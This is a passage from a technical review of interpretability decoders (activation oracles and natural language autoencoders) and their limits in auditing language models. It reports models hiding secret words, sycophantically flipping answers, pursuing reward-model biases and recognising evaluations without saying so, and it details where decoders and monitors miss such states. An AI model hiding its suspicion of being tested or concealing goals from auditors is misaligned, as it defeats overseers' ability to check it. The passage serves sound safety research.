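This limitation applies to particular decoders, not to decoding in general. Activation oracles, which have a broader training mix, had some success in a similar test on fictional people whose facts they had never seen.

### Activation oracles on realistic tasks

About 600,000 of an activation oracle's million training examples ask for words just before or after some position, so we should expect oracles to be good at text inversion. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a 2026 write-up from the MATS research programme, describes three tests on Qwen3-32B in which nearby text doesn't help.

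In one test, the model had to answer arithmetic problems without writing out any steps. The oracle read the activations just before each answer and had to predict the number. It gave "10" or "12" for nearly every problem, though the answers ranged from −8369 to 2408. The researchers note that the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's alternatives, but they didn't check this.

Another test concerned sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to suit the user. The researchers found about 200 prompts where a hint about the user's opinion flipped the model's verdict on a moral question, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned the hint. They scored the oracle by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen sycophantic response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The oracle reached 0.60 at best. A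 probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its training examples, so the true gap is probably smaller.

The last test kept the text the same and changed the model's state. The model solved problems that were complete, such as one giving a swimming pool's length and width, or missing something essential, such as one giving only the pool's floor area. At certain points, the researchers forced the model to write the same neutral words in both versions, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations at those words. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems and 57% of the incomplete ones.

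This is a strict control for text inversion, but a failure is hard to interpret. Those activations may not have contained the model's confusion, because information can stay at an earlier position until the model uses it.

The researchers also looked at 2,300 places where the model reconsidered while reasoning, and asked the oracle why. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. In 15 cases, they then edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to reconsider, without changing the words that the oracle read. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight of these cases, each time repeating a keyword from just before those words.

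On questions that Qwen models censor, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, the oracle detected censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and in seven of nine in the no-activation control. The oracle is a copy of Qwen, so the facts are already in its weights, and its training as an oracle seems to have made it less likely to withhold them. Nine attempts are too few to show that activations made it worse, but they show that a correct answer here needn't come from the activations.

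### Evidence that decoders can read hidden information

Some of the write-up's other results are more favourable. When the researchers weakly steered the model towards talking like a pirate, its reply looked normal, and a language model that read it detected nothing unusual. But the oracle described the steered model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". That description could not have come from the visible text or the oracle's general knowledge.

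Models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it provide similar evidence. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same text through three such models, each with a different secret, and decoded their activations with a verbalizer trained only on the original model. The three descriptions differed. Because the text and the verbalizer were the same each time, neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the differences.

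Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-word models. Text decoded from the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models. They also tested the approach on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely. It detected this better than a black-box baseline but did less well than the best existing methods for comparing two models. For ordinary documents, Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B usually identified traits such as a writer's native language more accurately from NLA text than from the document itself.

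### Blind spots that a decoder learns

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the activations of a model suspected of having a secret can make the oracle worse at reading that model, even though an auditor might do this to make it better. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained an oracle on each version's activations, using the same questions and answers every time.

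The effect was clearest for models trained only on secret-word conversations and taught to give clues. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

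The information doesn't seem to disappear inside the oracle. A probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the word the model was hiding, though it had only five words to choose from and may have identified the model instead of the word. Bersia and Gaintseva found better evidence by undoing the oracle's training in some of its layers. The probability of the right word rose the most when they did this for layers 18 to 23, and undoing the training in the early layers didn't help.

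A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret because the secret was present throughout its training but was never the answer to a question. If so, any decoder trained on a model with a constant hidden goal could learn to leave that goal out.

That doesn't always happen. The NLA that Anthropic built from its misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5 still mentioned reward models. Bersia and Gaintseva also tested only one small model, and the differences were smaller for versions that refused to give clues. But an oracle not mentioning a topic is weak evidence that the model isn't representing it, and auditors would benefit from also trying a decoder trained on the original model.

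### How a description can identify a state without explaining it

Even a decoder that reads privileged information may misdescribe it. The main argument of Šekrst and Geld concerns NLAs, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of an internal state is faithful only if the state really plays the role that the explanation gives it in producing the output.
2. NLA training scores a description by how closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.
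3. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor has to work out which activation it is, but not what the activation does.
4. Words about the activation's role therefore earn credit only for moving the reconstruction closer to the target, whether or not they are true.
5. So a good reconstruction score isn't evidence that the description is right about the activation's role.

Their example is a description with two parts: an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If we replace the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only as much as the new wording changes the reconstruction.

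Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that true claims do matter. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of those claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claims about an activation's role. They add that related false claims mattered more than unrelated ones, which we would expect if reconstruction depends on being close to the right topic rather than on being correct.

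The argument is right that the reconstruction score doesn't prove an explanation true, and Denamganaï's finding that one false claim barely changes the reconstruction supports this. But it shows only that training doesn't guarantee true explanations, not that they are usually false. A verbalizer that has learned how language models behave may often describe an activation's role correctly, even though training doesn't reward it for doing so. How often it does is an open empirical question.

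Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already recommend treating NLA text as a source of hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld think this advice works in the cases that need it least. We can use other methods to check an explanation of a wrong sum or a planned rhyme, but there may be no independent way to check a hypothesis about hidden goals or strategic deception in a real model.

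They propose that NLA reports put claims about an activation's role in a separate field and mark them as unverified until they pass a test. One test is to edit the claim, run both versions through the reconstructor, steer the model with the difference between the outputs, and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method when they changed "rewarded" to "penalized", and the test has the same weakness as their experiment, since the model may simply be responding to the meaning of the edit.

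### Whether NLAs detect suspicion of being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a good case for this argument because it matters for safety and nobody can observe it directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured it in Claude Opus 4.6 by decoding the activations at 50 random tokens of each response. A separate model acted as judge and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions expressed awareness of a test. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

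They then changed three things that should affect Claude's suspicion:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of real coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from awareness | The rate rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations |
| More realistic prompts | The rate was the same or lower on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise |

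On seven of the ten evaluations in the first row, Claude never wrote that it might be in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect awareness that a model doesn't put into words. They don't claim that the rates are calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that Claude believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use. They deny that any of the three changes shows that this state is a belief about being tested, because a state that encoded artificial wording or a benchmark's format would change in the same way.

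The objection is strong for the comparison with real use and for the realistic prompts, since both change the text. It is weaker for steering, which leaves the prompt alone. The researchers made the steering vectors by comparing activations on two matched prompts, one stating that the model was being tested and the other a control. Adding such a vector puts the idea of a test into the activations, so unsurprisingly the NLA's output then mentions one. Subtracting it is more informative. After subtraction, the output mentioned tests less often, which suggests that the NLA had been detecting something along that direction in Claude's ordinary activations. But this could be the thought "this looks like a benchmark question" without any belief about what is really going on.

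Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also explain why they didn't just ask Claude whether it was in a test. When asked afterwards, the model can reread the whole context and notice clues it had missed while answering, and a deceptive model might lie. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so they think it is less able to draw new conclusions, and its training rewards it for describing the activation fully. They present this as speculation, and elsewhere they acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't encode. That may have happened with the misaligned Haiku model.

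The NLA also missed suspicion that Claude had stated. In the blackmail test, Claude's written reasoning mentioned a test more often than the NLA text did. This is partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss one short remark in a long response. But the NLA text showed no awareness of a test even at tokens right next to the remark.

### A model that marks its own suspicion

A model's written remarks are an increasingly poor guide to whether it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from AISI on two versions of Claude. When AISI asked the models after an interaction, the older Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

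To get a label for each prompt, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism from Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep using the symbol in its answers without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning.

The symbol does seem to be related to evaluation. On a set of harmful requests used in safety testing, the model wrote it 5% of the time. This rose to 94% when the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation. When the prompt said it wasn't an evaluation, the rate was below 1% on every dataset in the comparison. With neither statement, the model wrote the symbol mainly on exam-style questions, including nearly all multiple-choice knowledge tests.

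The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations before the model wrote it. They built the probes, the J-lens and the activation oracle from the original Qwen model, so none of these tools could have learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each, read just before the model began to reason:

| Method | Real conversations | Reasoning benchmark | Evaluation-awareness benchmark | Trigger prompts | Median |
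|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| J-lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The scores on the reasoning benchmark are less impressive than they look because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.97. None of the methods clearly beat guessing on the trigger prompts.

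Training the oracle also added little. An untrained copy of the model that received the same activations had a median of 0.58 with its best question, compared with 0.63 for the oracle.

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is reliable yet, even though the cues in their tests are conspicuous. They didn't test NLAs, so the result doesn't directly contradict Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The result also depends on § being a good label for the model's belief that it is being tested. If the model learned to write § in response to exam formats rather than because of that belief, a decoder that read its beliefs correctly would still score badly. The model may also realise that it is in a test only partway through its reasoning, in which case an activation from before the reasoning can't show it. Donnelly and colleagues tried later positions too, but the results were no better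 overall.

### Predicting what would change a model's answer

Another way to judge decoded text is by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on thousands of odd behaviours that nobody had trained into the models. All four authors had helped develop activation oracles, NLAs or both.

In one example, Gemma-3-27B described `randomNum(10, 2)` as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. To test whether the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error, an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", and the error fell from 26 out of 30 responses to 1. The claim that renaming the parameters would change the behaviour was therefore known to be true. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false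 if it changed it by at most 15.

Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the transcript. In the other conditions, it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

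Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to find a benefit. They repeated the test with Qwen3-8B as the model under study and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. For short transcripts, they supplied the NLA's description of every token. None of these changes helped, because the tools improved some predictions but made about as many worse.

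The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among the claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the text explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, since the descriptions identified what was present but almost never stated its effect.

One defence is that NLAs are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to decide between them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore took the four case studies in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to explain a behaviour, including the replies in Russian and the ignored calculator. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the NLA's explanation was among the first three guesses in at least six out of ten attempts. This weakens the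 claim that NLAs led to ideas nobody would have had otherwise. However, the descriptions were written by people who already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier, and the models offered several causes while the NLA pointed to one.

The study's design limits what we can conclude from it. Every behaviour had a cause in the prompt that an edit could reveal, so the transcript always contained the relevant feature, and privileged information from the activations should matter least in such cases. With secret-word models, by contrast, the hidden word shows up in the activations and nowhere in the text. Karvonen and colleagues accept that decoders are most valuable for questions that no edit to the prompt can settle, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of a test changed its behaviour. They still regard the result as a bad sign for those harder cases.

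They suggest several explanations for the failure. The link between a cause and its effect may not be in the activations, in which case we would have to study the model's weights. Or it may be there, but current tools don't bring it out. The NLA described each activation separately, while a cause and its effect are often at different positions. But the activation oracle could read a whole stretch of the transcript at once and did no better, so giving a decoder more positions isn't enough.

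## What one vector leaves out

One activation will often hold too little to connect a cause with its effect, however good the decoder is. The general argument for this runs as follows:

1. A decoder that receives one activation can't reveal more about the rest of the computation than that activation holds.
2. The model keeps many results at other positions and layers, and fetches them only when it needs them.
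3. Until the model fetches a result, the activation at the current position may hold nothing about it.
4. A single activation will therefore usually leave out part of the model's reasoning, and no decoder can recover that part from it.

The conclusion applies to each activation on its own. A result that is missing from the activation at token 5,000 may be easy to read from the one at token 400, but whoever is decoding has to know to look there.

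### The limit on what a decoder can add

The claim that a decoder can't add anything comes from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let C be something about the computation that varies from one context to another, such as the notice period in a contract that the model has read. Let z be the text that the decoder writes. If the decoder's only input is h_l(t), then

I(C; z) ≤ I(C; h_l(t))

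Mutual information, written I, is the average amount, in bits, by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If half of all contracts have a notice period of thirty days and the other half have sixty, a text that always gives the right period carries one bit about it. If the activation at token 5,000 has the same distribution under both notice periods, it carries zero bits about the period, and so does any text a decoder writes from that activation alone.

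A decoder can still guess correctly. If 90% of contracts have a notice period of thirty days, a decoder that always writes "thirty days" is right 90% of the time. Its text carries no information about a particular contract's notice period, because the decoder would write the same thing about a contract with a sixty-day period.

We can also calculate the maximum information each kind of readout could hold. If the vocabulary has 131,072 (2^17) tokens, picking one takes 17 bits.

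| | Calculation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of 25 words | 25 × 17 | 425 bits |
| Description of 500 tokens | 500 × 17 | 8,500 bits |
| Activation of 4,096 numbers, 16 bits each | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 bits |
| Context of 10,000 tokens | 10,000 × 17 | 170,000 bits |

The table's figures are upper limits that give a sense of scale, and the real amounts are much lower. Most sequences of tokens are gibberish, so a description in normal English uses only a fraction of its 8,500 bits, and part of every activation is probably rounding noise. At full capacity, a description could hold 13% of the bits in one activation, and a list of 25 words could hold less than 1%. The grid of 360,000 activations could store about 24 billion bits, but the model computes all of it from the 170,000 bits of the context, so the grid must be extremely redundant.

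A decoder therefore has to leave things out, but it may still include what matters most to the reader. For example, it can say in a few words that the model suspects it is being tested, and omit the number of characters in the current line, which the reader may not need.

### Why an exact vector would leave nothing out

Taken literally, the argument conflicts with another theorem. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts give a transformer different activations at the last token, and that this remains true after training. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that the proof's conditions all hold for GPT-2, an early language model. If no two prompts share an activation, the exact activation at token 10,000 identifies all 10,000 tokens, and the rest of the grid can be computed from those tokens and the model's weights. In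 the strict sense of information theory, the last activation would then contain everything the model has computed so far, and the data-processing inequality would not rule out recovering any of it.

One activation could have room for 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, even though computers store numbers with limited precision. At 16 bits per number, an activation of 4,096 numbers holds at most 65,536 bits. If ordinary text carries about 3 bits per token, 10,000 tokens carry about 30,000 bits. Many of the 2^170,000 possible contexts of that length must share an activation, but nearly all of them are gibberish, so this is weak evidence that ordinary contexts must share one.

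Information can be present in an activation without being usable. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* makes this distinction about the input text. Only one input could have produced the activations, but computing it efficiently is difficult, even with the last-layer activation at every position. A changed word at token 400 might alter the activation at token 10,000 only in its last decimal places. Neither the model's later layers nor a decoder trained on ordinary text is likely to respond to such a small difference. A decoder that could use it would be doing pure text inversion, because it would be recovering the text and working out what the model must have done with it.

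So the argument should be about information that a practical decoder can use. This makes it more realistic but also weaker, because the data-processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. The numbers 17 and 23 determine their product, but the product is easier to read once someone has multiplied them. Similarly, a decoder can do its own computation on an activation and output a result that the model never computed. Whether single activations leave out anything important is therefore an empirical question.

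### Where models keep results until they need them

Some of the evidence comes from experiments on Claude. In the rigged calculator experiment, the attribution graph suggested that Claude fetched its earlier result, 491, through attention when it wrote its final answer. In the experiment on rewards for even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude strongly encoded the reward at one token, the closing bracket of a tag in the system prompt. Steering Claude at that token alone changed the numbers it gave after the user's question, so the effect can only have reached the answer through attention.

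*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) provides more systematic evidence on how models recall facts. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model should complete with "German". They looked for the layers that had to process the name for the model to answer correctly.

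To find these layers, the researchers ran a second prompt with a different name of the same length, such as Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". They then replaced the activations at Merkel's name with those from the Gates prompt at some layers. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the original activations at those layers. The remaining layers were often not consecutive, and averaged about six for Llama and eight for Qwen, counting the initial embedding. In about 80% of cases, the researchers also found a second, deeper set of layers that was enough to produce the answer.

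To test whether the end product was enough, they then supplied the activations from the last needed layer onward and used the Gates activations for all earlier layers. Llama failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. Later positions can read from the name at every layer, not just the last needed one, and the models often relied on this. In 50.1% of cases for Llama and 63.8% for Qwen, at least one of the needed layers had to pass information directly to later positions.

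Some of these failures may have happened because the Gates activations interfered with the model's retrieval, rather than because information was missing. The final activation at Merkel's name might also contain "German" in a form a decoder could read, even where the model also drew on earlier layers. The decoder could then give the right fact but miss part of how the model retrieved it.

The division of labour is easier to see in Mamba models, a type of language model without attention. They carry information forward in a recurrent state, a running summary of the text that they update at every token. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, built separate J-lenses for the residual stream and the recurrent state. They scored from 0 to 1 how reliably each lens ranked a known intermediate concept near the top of its list. For Mamba-2, the score on problems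 about the order of arithmetic operations was 0.460 for the residual stream and 0.795 for the state. On two-step factual questions, it was 0.475 for the residual stream and 0.679 for both together. Scrambling the state's numbers lowered the combined score to 0.431, so the gain came from the state's contents.

Across four Mamba models, adding the recurrent state improved the readout on at least five of six kinds of task. Transformers have no such state, but the keys and values at earlier positions play a similar role. This suggests that a lens that reads only the current activation could miss a lot in transformers too, although Wang and Reid's main comparisons don't measure how much.

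### Whether the middle-to-late layers gather what matters

Someone could accept all this and still defend single-vector readouts. Attention brings stored results to the current position when the model needs them, so a decoder may only need to read the right layer at the right moment. Decoders usually read a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their main NLAs.

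*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which describes the UAV decoder, supports this choice. The researchers trained decoders on activations from layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33 of Qwen3-4B and tested them on classifying, summarizing and answering questions about a text. Performance generally rose from the early layers to the middle ones and was best in the middle-to-late layers. But the texts were at most 64 tokens long, so the model had little information to gather. Even then, the researchers say the decoder had limited ability to recover fine details and the gist of a text from one activation. Also, the layer that is best on average for describing short texts may not be the best for finding a particular thought.

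In the audit of the misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5, only text decoded from the earlier of two layers revealed the link to reward models. Text from the later layer, two thirds of the way through the network, often mentioned particular biases that the model had learned. An auditor who used only that layer could have learned about the biases and missed what connected them.

The later NLA might have failed to express something that was in the activation. But earlier work on the same model, using a different method, also found no features for reward-model bias in the later layers, which suggests that the idea was weaker or absent there. The researchers chose a layer just before the midpoint because that work had found such a feature there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have this clue about which layer to read.

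The choice of layer also affected the experiment on rhyming couplets. Besides steering Claude with the difference between two descriptions, the researchers tried replacing the whole activation at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited description. This didn't change the rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6, where they used an NLA for a layer two thirds of the way through the model. In Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently changed the rhyme to "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The two models may differ in other ways, and the researchers suggest other reasons for their limited success with Opus, including that the plan may be "diffuse across tokens".

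### How much a description depends on its position

NLA descriptions are largely about the token they come from. In an informal test, a researcher generated 40,000 descriptions with the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B, half from ordinary documents and half from chats. Nearly all the descriptions the researcher read had three parts. The first gave the type of document and its subject, the second quoted and explained the nearby text, and the third described the current token and what might follow. Deleting the third part made the reconstruction much worse, while deleting the first two had little effect.

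This fits the earlier finding that an NLA whose warm start covered only the final token reached nearly the normal FVE. An NLA can score well while describing the wider context badly, so the finding doesn't mean that activations contain little about that context. The warm start may add to the problem, since Claude's instructions required the last item in every description to be about the end of the text.

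In the same test, activations at whole words were easy to reconstruct, while those at spaces and punctuation marks were hard. The researcher thinks this is because a word such as "rhythmic" reveals most of what the model is likely to be representing, while a space can occur in any context. If so, NLAs may be worst at the positions where they would be most useful, since the oracle lens often produced comments on the situation from Claude's activations at full stops and line breaks.

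The choice of position can also affect whether an audit finds anything. In the blackmail test, the sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss Claude's stated suspicion. If the remark took up 40 of 4,000 tokens, or 1%, the chance that all 50 samples would miss it is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* is the largest study of this question. It used the released NLAs for four open models to describe every position in four sets of transcripts, producing 4.7 million descriptions. For the models trained to hide a secret word, the word appeared in the descriptions of 14 to 27% of positions. Decoding one random position would therefore miss the word at least 73% of the time, even though the model was hiding it throughout the conversation.

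Another set of transcripts contained prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a document to make a model abandon its task. A separate model classified each description by whether it was about an injection. The rate of positive classifications was 13 to 66 times as high for positions inside the planted text as for positions outside it. This difference helps locate an injection, but it also means that most descriptions from elsewhere in the transcript gave no sign of one, including those at later positions where the model could already have read it.

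### A test on unwritten mathematics

In June 2026, researchers tested whether NLAs can reveal a chain of reasoning that a model doesn't write down. They gave three open models about 900 competition problems for school pupils and made the models answer immediately. They then decoded the activation at the last position before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the decoded text five times, and the researchers took the median grade.

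The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was of little use. These are the results for the other two models on the 123 easiest problems, of which each model answered 45 correctly:

| The decoded text… | Gemma-3-27B, right | Gemma-3-27B, wrong | Llama-3.3-70B, right | Llama-3.3-70B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| makes clear which answer the model will give | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
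| at least hints at reasoning behind the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| resembles a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best cases was a question about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The text decoded from Gemma contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2, along with some stray numbers. On most problems, a reader couldn't have reconstructed the steps from the decoded text.

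The text could also be guesswork. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problems, but not the activations, and asked it to imitate the NLA's descriptions. The best of ten imitations gave about as good a reconstruction as the real description, though a single imitation usually did worse. A correct answer is also easier to explain than a wrong one, so a verbalizer that recovered the problem and guessed the steps could produce the pattern in the table.

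The NLAs weren't sensitive enough to track details reliably. One experiment varied only the price of a can of soup in a problem about how many cans a dollar would buy. For all three models, the NLA's reconstructions were further from the true activations than the average activation for these variants was, so the FVE within this set would be below 0. Gemma's NLA picked up some of the differences between prices, but with a lot of noise.

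The poor result probably reflects the limits of current NLAs more than the limits of reading one position. When the researchers prevented the last position from using information from most layers of the positions between the problem and the answer, the models' answers changed fairly little. This suggests that most of the relevant computation happened at the position the researchers decoded.

The choice of layer may have mattered more. In a small test, probes on the last layer predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time. Probes on the layer that the NLA reads did no better than always guessing "1". Gemma may not have settled on an answer by that layer, in which case even a perfect description couldn't have included it. The order of steps can also show up across layers. When Gemma had to find the number of diagonals in an octagon, the formula n(n−3)/2 first appeared in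 text decoded from layer 38, and the answer, 20, appeared at layer 39. Text from a single layer wouldn't show which came first, though Gemma may have remembered the answer without using the formula.

The researchers also tried an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. Given the activations from the problem text, it reliably wrote convincing solutions with the right answer. But it did so about as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong, so it seems to have recovered the problem from the activations and solved it itself. Giving a decoder more activations can fill in what one vector leaves out, but it also gives the decoder more information it can use to make up an explanation.

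### The cost of reading every token

The obvious remedy, decoding every position, would take far more computation than reading the context. At about 500 output tokens per activation, a 10,000-token context would require 5 million tokens of description for one layer and 180 million for all 36. Because the verbalizer is a full copy of the model, writing the descriptions for just one layer takes roughly 500 times as much computation as the model needed to read the context.

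The released NLAs for open models produce shorter descriptions, of about 130 tokens each, but describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer still takes about 1.3 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit at transcripts of about 10,000 tokens, and many transcripts in real audits are longer.

Someone also has to read the results. Five million tokens is about 3.75 million words, which would take a person 250 hours at 250 words a minute. In practice, another model would do the reading, and it would face more false alarms as we decoded more positions. Suppose 1 description in 1,000 wrongly suggests that the model suspects a test, and these errors are independent. If we flag a transcript whenever any description mentions such a suspicion, we would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts when decoding 50 positions in each, and nearly all of them when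 decoding 10,000. We would need a stricter rule, such as requiring several descriptions to agree.

Choosing the most promising positions before decoding would take less computation. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bowkis and Africa decoded eight evenly spaced positions in each transcript. They found that descriptions from generic positions mostly covered the format of the local text, and that choosing positions by attention weight was no better than even spacing.

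The new study compared thirteen signals that can be calculated while the language model reads the transcript, including how surprising each token was, where attention went and how much the activation changed from the previous token. It also tested a simple statistical model that used only the structure of the chat, such as who wrote each token and its position. This statistical model ranked positions better than the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of language model and dataset. Some signals failed badly when the researchers could decode only one position, because they often selected a token, such as the first in the transcript, where a few very large numbers dominate the activation and the description was never relevant.

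The researchers then decoded 5% of the positions in each transcript and counted how often at least one description was relevant to the threat. The table gives this as a share of the success rate from decoding every position, along with the result when they required three relevant descriptions:

| Transcripts | Random positions | Chosen by chat structure | Chosen by chat structure, three required |
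|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections | 76.1% | 99.5% | 78.5% |
| Secret words | 59.4% | 95.8% | 56.8% |
| Attempts to extract an access code | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

For a context of 10,000 tokens, decoding 5% of positions would take 250,000 tokens instead of 5 million. But the typical transcripts in these datasets were only 74 to 264 tokens long, and the threat was always in a predictable part of the conversation. On a fourth dataset, where models lied and the evidence was spread throughout the transcript, the structure-based method kept only 81.3% of the success rate. The method also had to learn from transcripts in which the researchers had already decoded and labelled every position, so an auditor looking for a new kind of problem would have to do the same first.

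The results for three descriptions matter because repetition across descriptions is one of the few signs that a claim is true. Under the study's main measure, a description succeeds if it is relevant to the threat, even if its details are wrong. The verbalizer describes each chosen activation separately, so even with a perfect choice of positions, the reader must work out how the descriptions fit together.

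## Decoders that read several layers and positions

A decoder can take several activations at once and write a single description or answer. The activations can come from different layers, different positions, or both. Researchers have tried this with activation oracles and NLAs, and how much it helped depended heavily on what they were looking for.

### Oracles that read several layers

The original activation oracles were trained on activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, but each question came with activations from only one of these layers. Karvonen and colleagues found that simple classification worked about equally well anywhere in this range, but the oracles were better at uncovering secrets from the halfway layer than from the three-quarters layer. An auditor won't usually know which layer suits a question, so it makes sense to supply several.

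An independent researcher built oracles of this kind for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For N layers and K positions, the oracle's input contains N × K vectors, arranged one layer after another. The oracle's attention can pick out one layer or combine several.

The researcher tested these oracles on seven kinds of yes-or-no question they hadn't been trained on, using one position from each text. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 65% with one layer to about 72% with three and 74 to 76% with six. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 70% to between 76% and 78% with three layers. Extra layers made little difference on the kinds of question the oracles had been trained on.

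The largest gains were on whether a text was in a particular language and whether a sentence was about one person. The researcher suggests that the model works out such things in early layers, so an oracle reading from the middle layers could miss them. This is plausible, but the researcher didn't check which layers the oracle used. These questions can also be answered by reading the text, so the gains don't show that extra layers help with what a model hasn't written down. The answers were still fragile. Adding "Hi" before a question about whether a model gave harmful information changed an oracle's answer from yes to no.

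In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) combined extra layers with three other changes to the oracle's training. The most important was a new set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from that part's activations. The researchers also trained the oracle on the model's own writing instead of web pages, and doubled the strength of the inserted activations.

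On AObench, a collection of eleven tests where guessing scores 0, the four changes together raised the oracles' score from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, and the model's own writing alone to 0.274. Reading layer 22 instead of layer 18 gained 0.025, and reading layers 21 to 25 together gained 0.05.

Bauer and colleagues concluded that an auditor could get most of the benefit of extra layers by choosing one layer about 65% of the way through the network. But they used layers 21 to 25, which are adjacent and have a lot in common, so this was a weak test of what other layers can add. Layers spread across the whole network might have helped more.

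### Identical words from different contexts

One of the AObench tests, "Not Just Reading Tokens", controls for text inversion. The researchers take the same run of words from two texts that differ earlier, and give the oracle only the activations at those words. To pass, the oracle must give meaningfully different answers for the two texts, whereas one that recovered only the shared words would answer the same way both times.

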